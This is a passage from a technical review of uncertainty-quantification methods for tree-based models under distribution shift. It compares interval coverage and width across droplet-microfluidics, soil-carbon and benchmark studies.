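$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

the number of equally weighted points that would carry the same information. It was 38 for concrete, 12 for heating and 7 for yachts. On the four data sets where it exceeded 120, at most 1% of the intervals were infinite. Using the exact weights instead of estimated ones did not help, since the share of infinite intervals on six data sets was then 28% instead of 26%.

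Finite prediction intervals beyond the data require an assumption that doesn't come from the data. One possible assumption is that the outcome changes no faster outside the data than within it. For the six points, ignoring noise, the change from one point to the next lies between −1 and 6, so the outcome at x = 8 would lie between 10 and 24. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) adds extrapolation bounds to prediction intervals. On the biomass and abalone data, standard intervals had too little coverage in some extrapolation tests, while the adjusted intervals avoided this but were slightly too wide. Their coverage still depends on whether the assumption suits the problem.

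### Droplets from unfamiliar devices

Microfluidic devices make tiny droplets in narrow channels. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested whether models could predict droplet diameters for devices and chemicals missing from the training data. The table compares 90% intervals from a quantile forest, the same intervals after conformal correction, and split conformal intervals around XGBoost predictions. Error is the forest's mean absolute percentage error.

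| Test data | Forest error | Forest coverage | Forest coverage, conformalised | XGBoost coverage, split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 8% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| New channel geometries | 12% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Results from other publications | 12% | 78% | 81% | 45% |
| Double emulsions, after training on single ones | 21% | 53% | 53% | 33% |
| Single emulsions, after training on double ones | 72% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
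| Second data set, random split | 6% | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Second data set, new chemicals | 10% | 83% | 76% | 53% |

Double emulsions, which are droplets inside larger droplets, have a different range of outcomes from single emulsions, and this explains much of the low coverage (7%) in the reverse transfer. The models predict diameter relative to channel size, and 82% of the single-emulsion outcomes were below the lowest double-emulsion outcome. A quantile forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training outcomes, so its uncorrected intervals could contain at most 18% of the single-emulsion outcomes.

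The forest's uncertainty estimate could also fail to rank the candidates by error. Zhang measured uncertainty as the gap between the upper and lower quantiles divided by the prediction, then dropped the most uncertain candidates step by step and measured the average error of the rest. In the transfer from single to double emulsions, this average was 31%, compared with 21% when candidates were dropped at random. On random splits of the same data, selecting by relative gap usually gave lower errors than random selection.

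A Gaussian process's intervals contained 96% of outcomes in that transfer, but they averaged 49 micrometres wide, while the median droplet was 35 micrometres across. The forest's intervals averaged 10 micrometres. In the opposite direction, the Gaussian process's intervals averaged 162 micrometres but contained only 65% of outcomes.

Weighted conformal intervals around XGBoost predictions were all infinite in both transfers between emulsion types and for the results from other publications. For new chemicals, a third of the intervals were infinite and the finite ones contained only 66% of outcomes, which suggests that both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes had changed.

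Zhang examined one such chemical, the detergent Triton X-100, in a stricter test where the outcomes of 87 experiments stayed hidden until the predictions were final. Each input was within its training range, so a simple range check accepted all 87 experiments. Nominal 90% split conformal intervals contained 45% of the outcomes, and the model overestimated droplet size in 85% of cases.

In further tests with hidden outcomes, coverage depended heavily on what was new. Split conformal intervals covered 90% and 82% of outcomes for new fluids in two droplet data sets, but 23% and 33% for new devices. In a collection of nanoparticle results, they covered 94% for both a new lipid and a new publication. The training data there already came from 33 papers, so large differences between sources probably made the held-out errors large too.

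This suggests holding out whole devices or sources when calibrating the intervals. On results from other publications, conformalised quantile regression calibrated on random rows gave 52% coverage with an average interval width of 34 micrometres. Calibrating it on device geometries absent from the training rows raised coverage to 85% and the average width to 90 micrometres. The wider intervals reflect how much errors vary between devices, but they help only if a new device differs from the training data no more than the held-out devices did.

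### Soil carbon in Estonia

*Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* (Hints, Aunap and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Estonian soil-carbon study, which compared five ways of getting 90% intervals from random forests on 1,004 soil samples. The study measured coverage by five-fold cross-validation, without a deliberate distribution shift. "By land use" means that arable land, forest, grassland and wetland each get a separate correction. Widths are in percentage points of carbon.

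| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | 92% | 19.7 |
| Conformalised quantile forest | 90% | 20.4 |
| Conformalised quantile forest, by land use | 92% | 20.6 |
| Second forest that adapts the width to local errors | 94% | 21.3 |
| Split conformal, by land use | 91% | 27.8 |

All five have about the right coverage overall, and the first three have very similar interval scores. Coverage varies somewhat by sample type. For example, the conformalised forest covered 88% of forest samples and all of the wetland samples, although there were only 35 wetland samples.

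The map gives more relevant evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers compared interval widths with Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index across the whole country. The correlation was very weak for most methods and −0.24 for the second forest, whose intervals tended to be slightly narrower at less familiar places. Some places outside the area of applicability did not have especially wide intervals. Only 1.7% of the map lay outside that area, so a failure there would hardly affect average coverage, though it could matter a great deal to someone managing that land.

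### Methods missing from the benchmark

Lawal and colleagues did not include jackknife intervals, CatBoost ensembles or IBUG. The best evidence on the jackknife comes from *JAWS*, by Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022). They trained random forests and neural networks on 200 points from each of five data sets, then drew test points with a bias towards some inputs. On the aircraft wing noise data, the ordinary jackknife+ lost coverage.

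Their remedy weights each lower and upper value in the jackknife+, as weighted conformal prediction weights held-out errors. With these weights, average coverage stayed above the 90% target on all five data sets, for both forests and neural networks. The guaranteed coverage is still only 80%, under the same conditions as for weighted conformal prediction. The intervals were about as wide as those from weighted split conformal prediction, but their coverage varied less between repetitions. Under an extreme shift, the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

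These results only partly apply to the out-of-bag intervals of Kim and colleagues. Prinster and colleagues retrained the model once for each training point, leaving that point out. Their main experiments used the true weights, which a user would have to estimate, but additional experiments with estimated weights gave similar results.

The closest test of CatBoost ensembles uses temperature forecasts from *Shifts* (2021), a collection of data sets designed to include both familiar and shifted conditions. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compares a single CatBoost model with an ensemble of ten, where every model predicts a mean and a variance. It groups the forecasts by predicted variance and compares each group's actual error with its predicted standard deviation.

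The average gap between the actual error and the stated standard deviation was 1.08 times the stated value for the ensemble and 3.55 times for the single model. If the errors exceeded the stated value in every group, they were about 2.1 and 4.6 times that value. With normal errors, nominal 95% intervals would then contain roughly 65% and 33% of outcomes. These coverage figures are rough estimates because Lakara and colleagues do not report coverage, nor do they separate the effect of the shift from poor calibration on familiar data. The gaps still suggest that an ensemble can be much better calibrated than a single model and remain overconfident.

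There seem to be no published tests of IBUG's coverage under shift. Brophy and Lowd tested it on 22 data sets but did not deliberately make the training and test conditions differ. Beyond the training range, IBUG's boosted prediction and its choice of neighbours both stop changing, so its intervals would probably fail there in much the same way as the other tree-based intervals.
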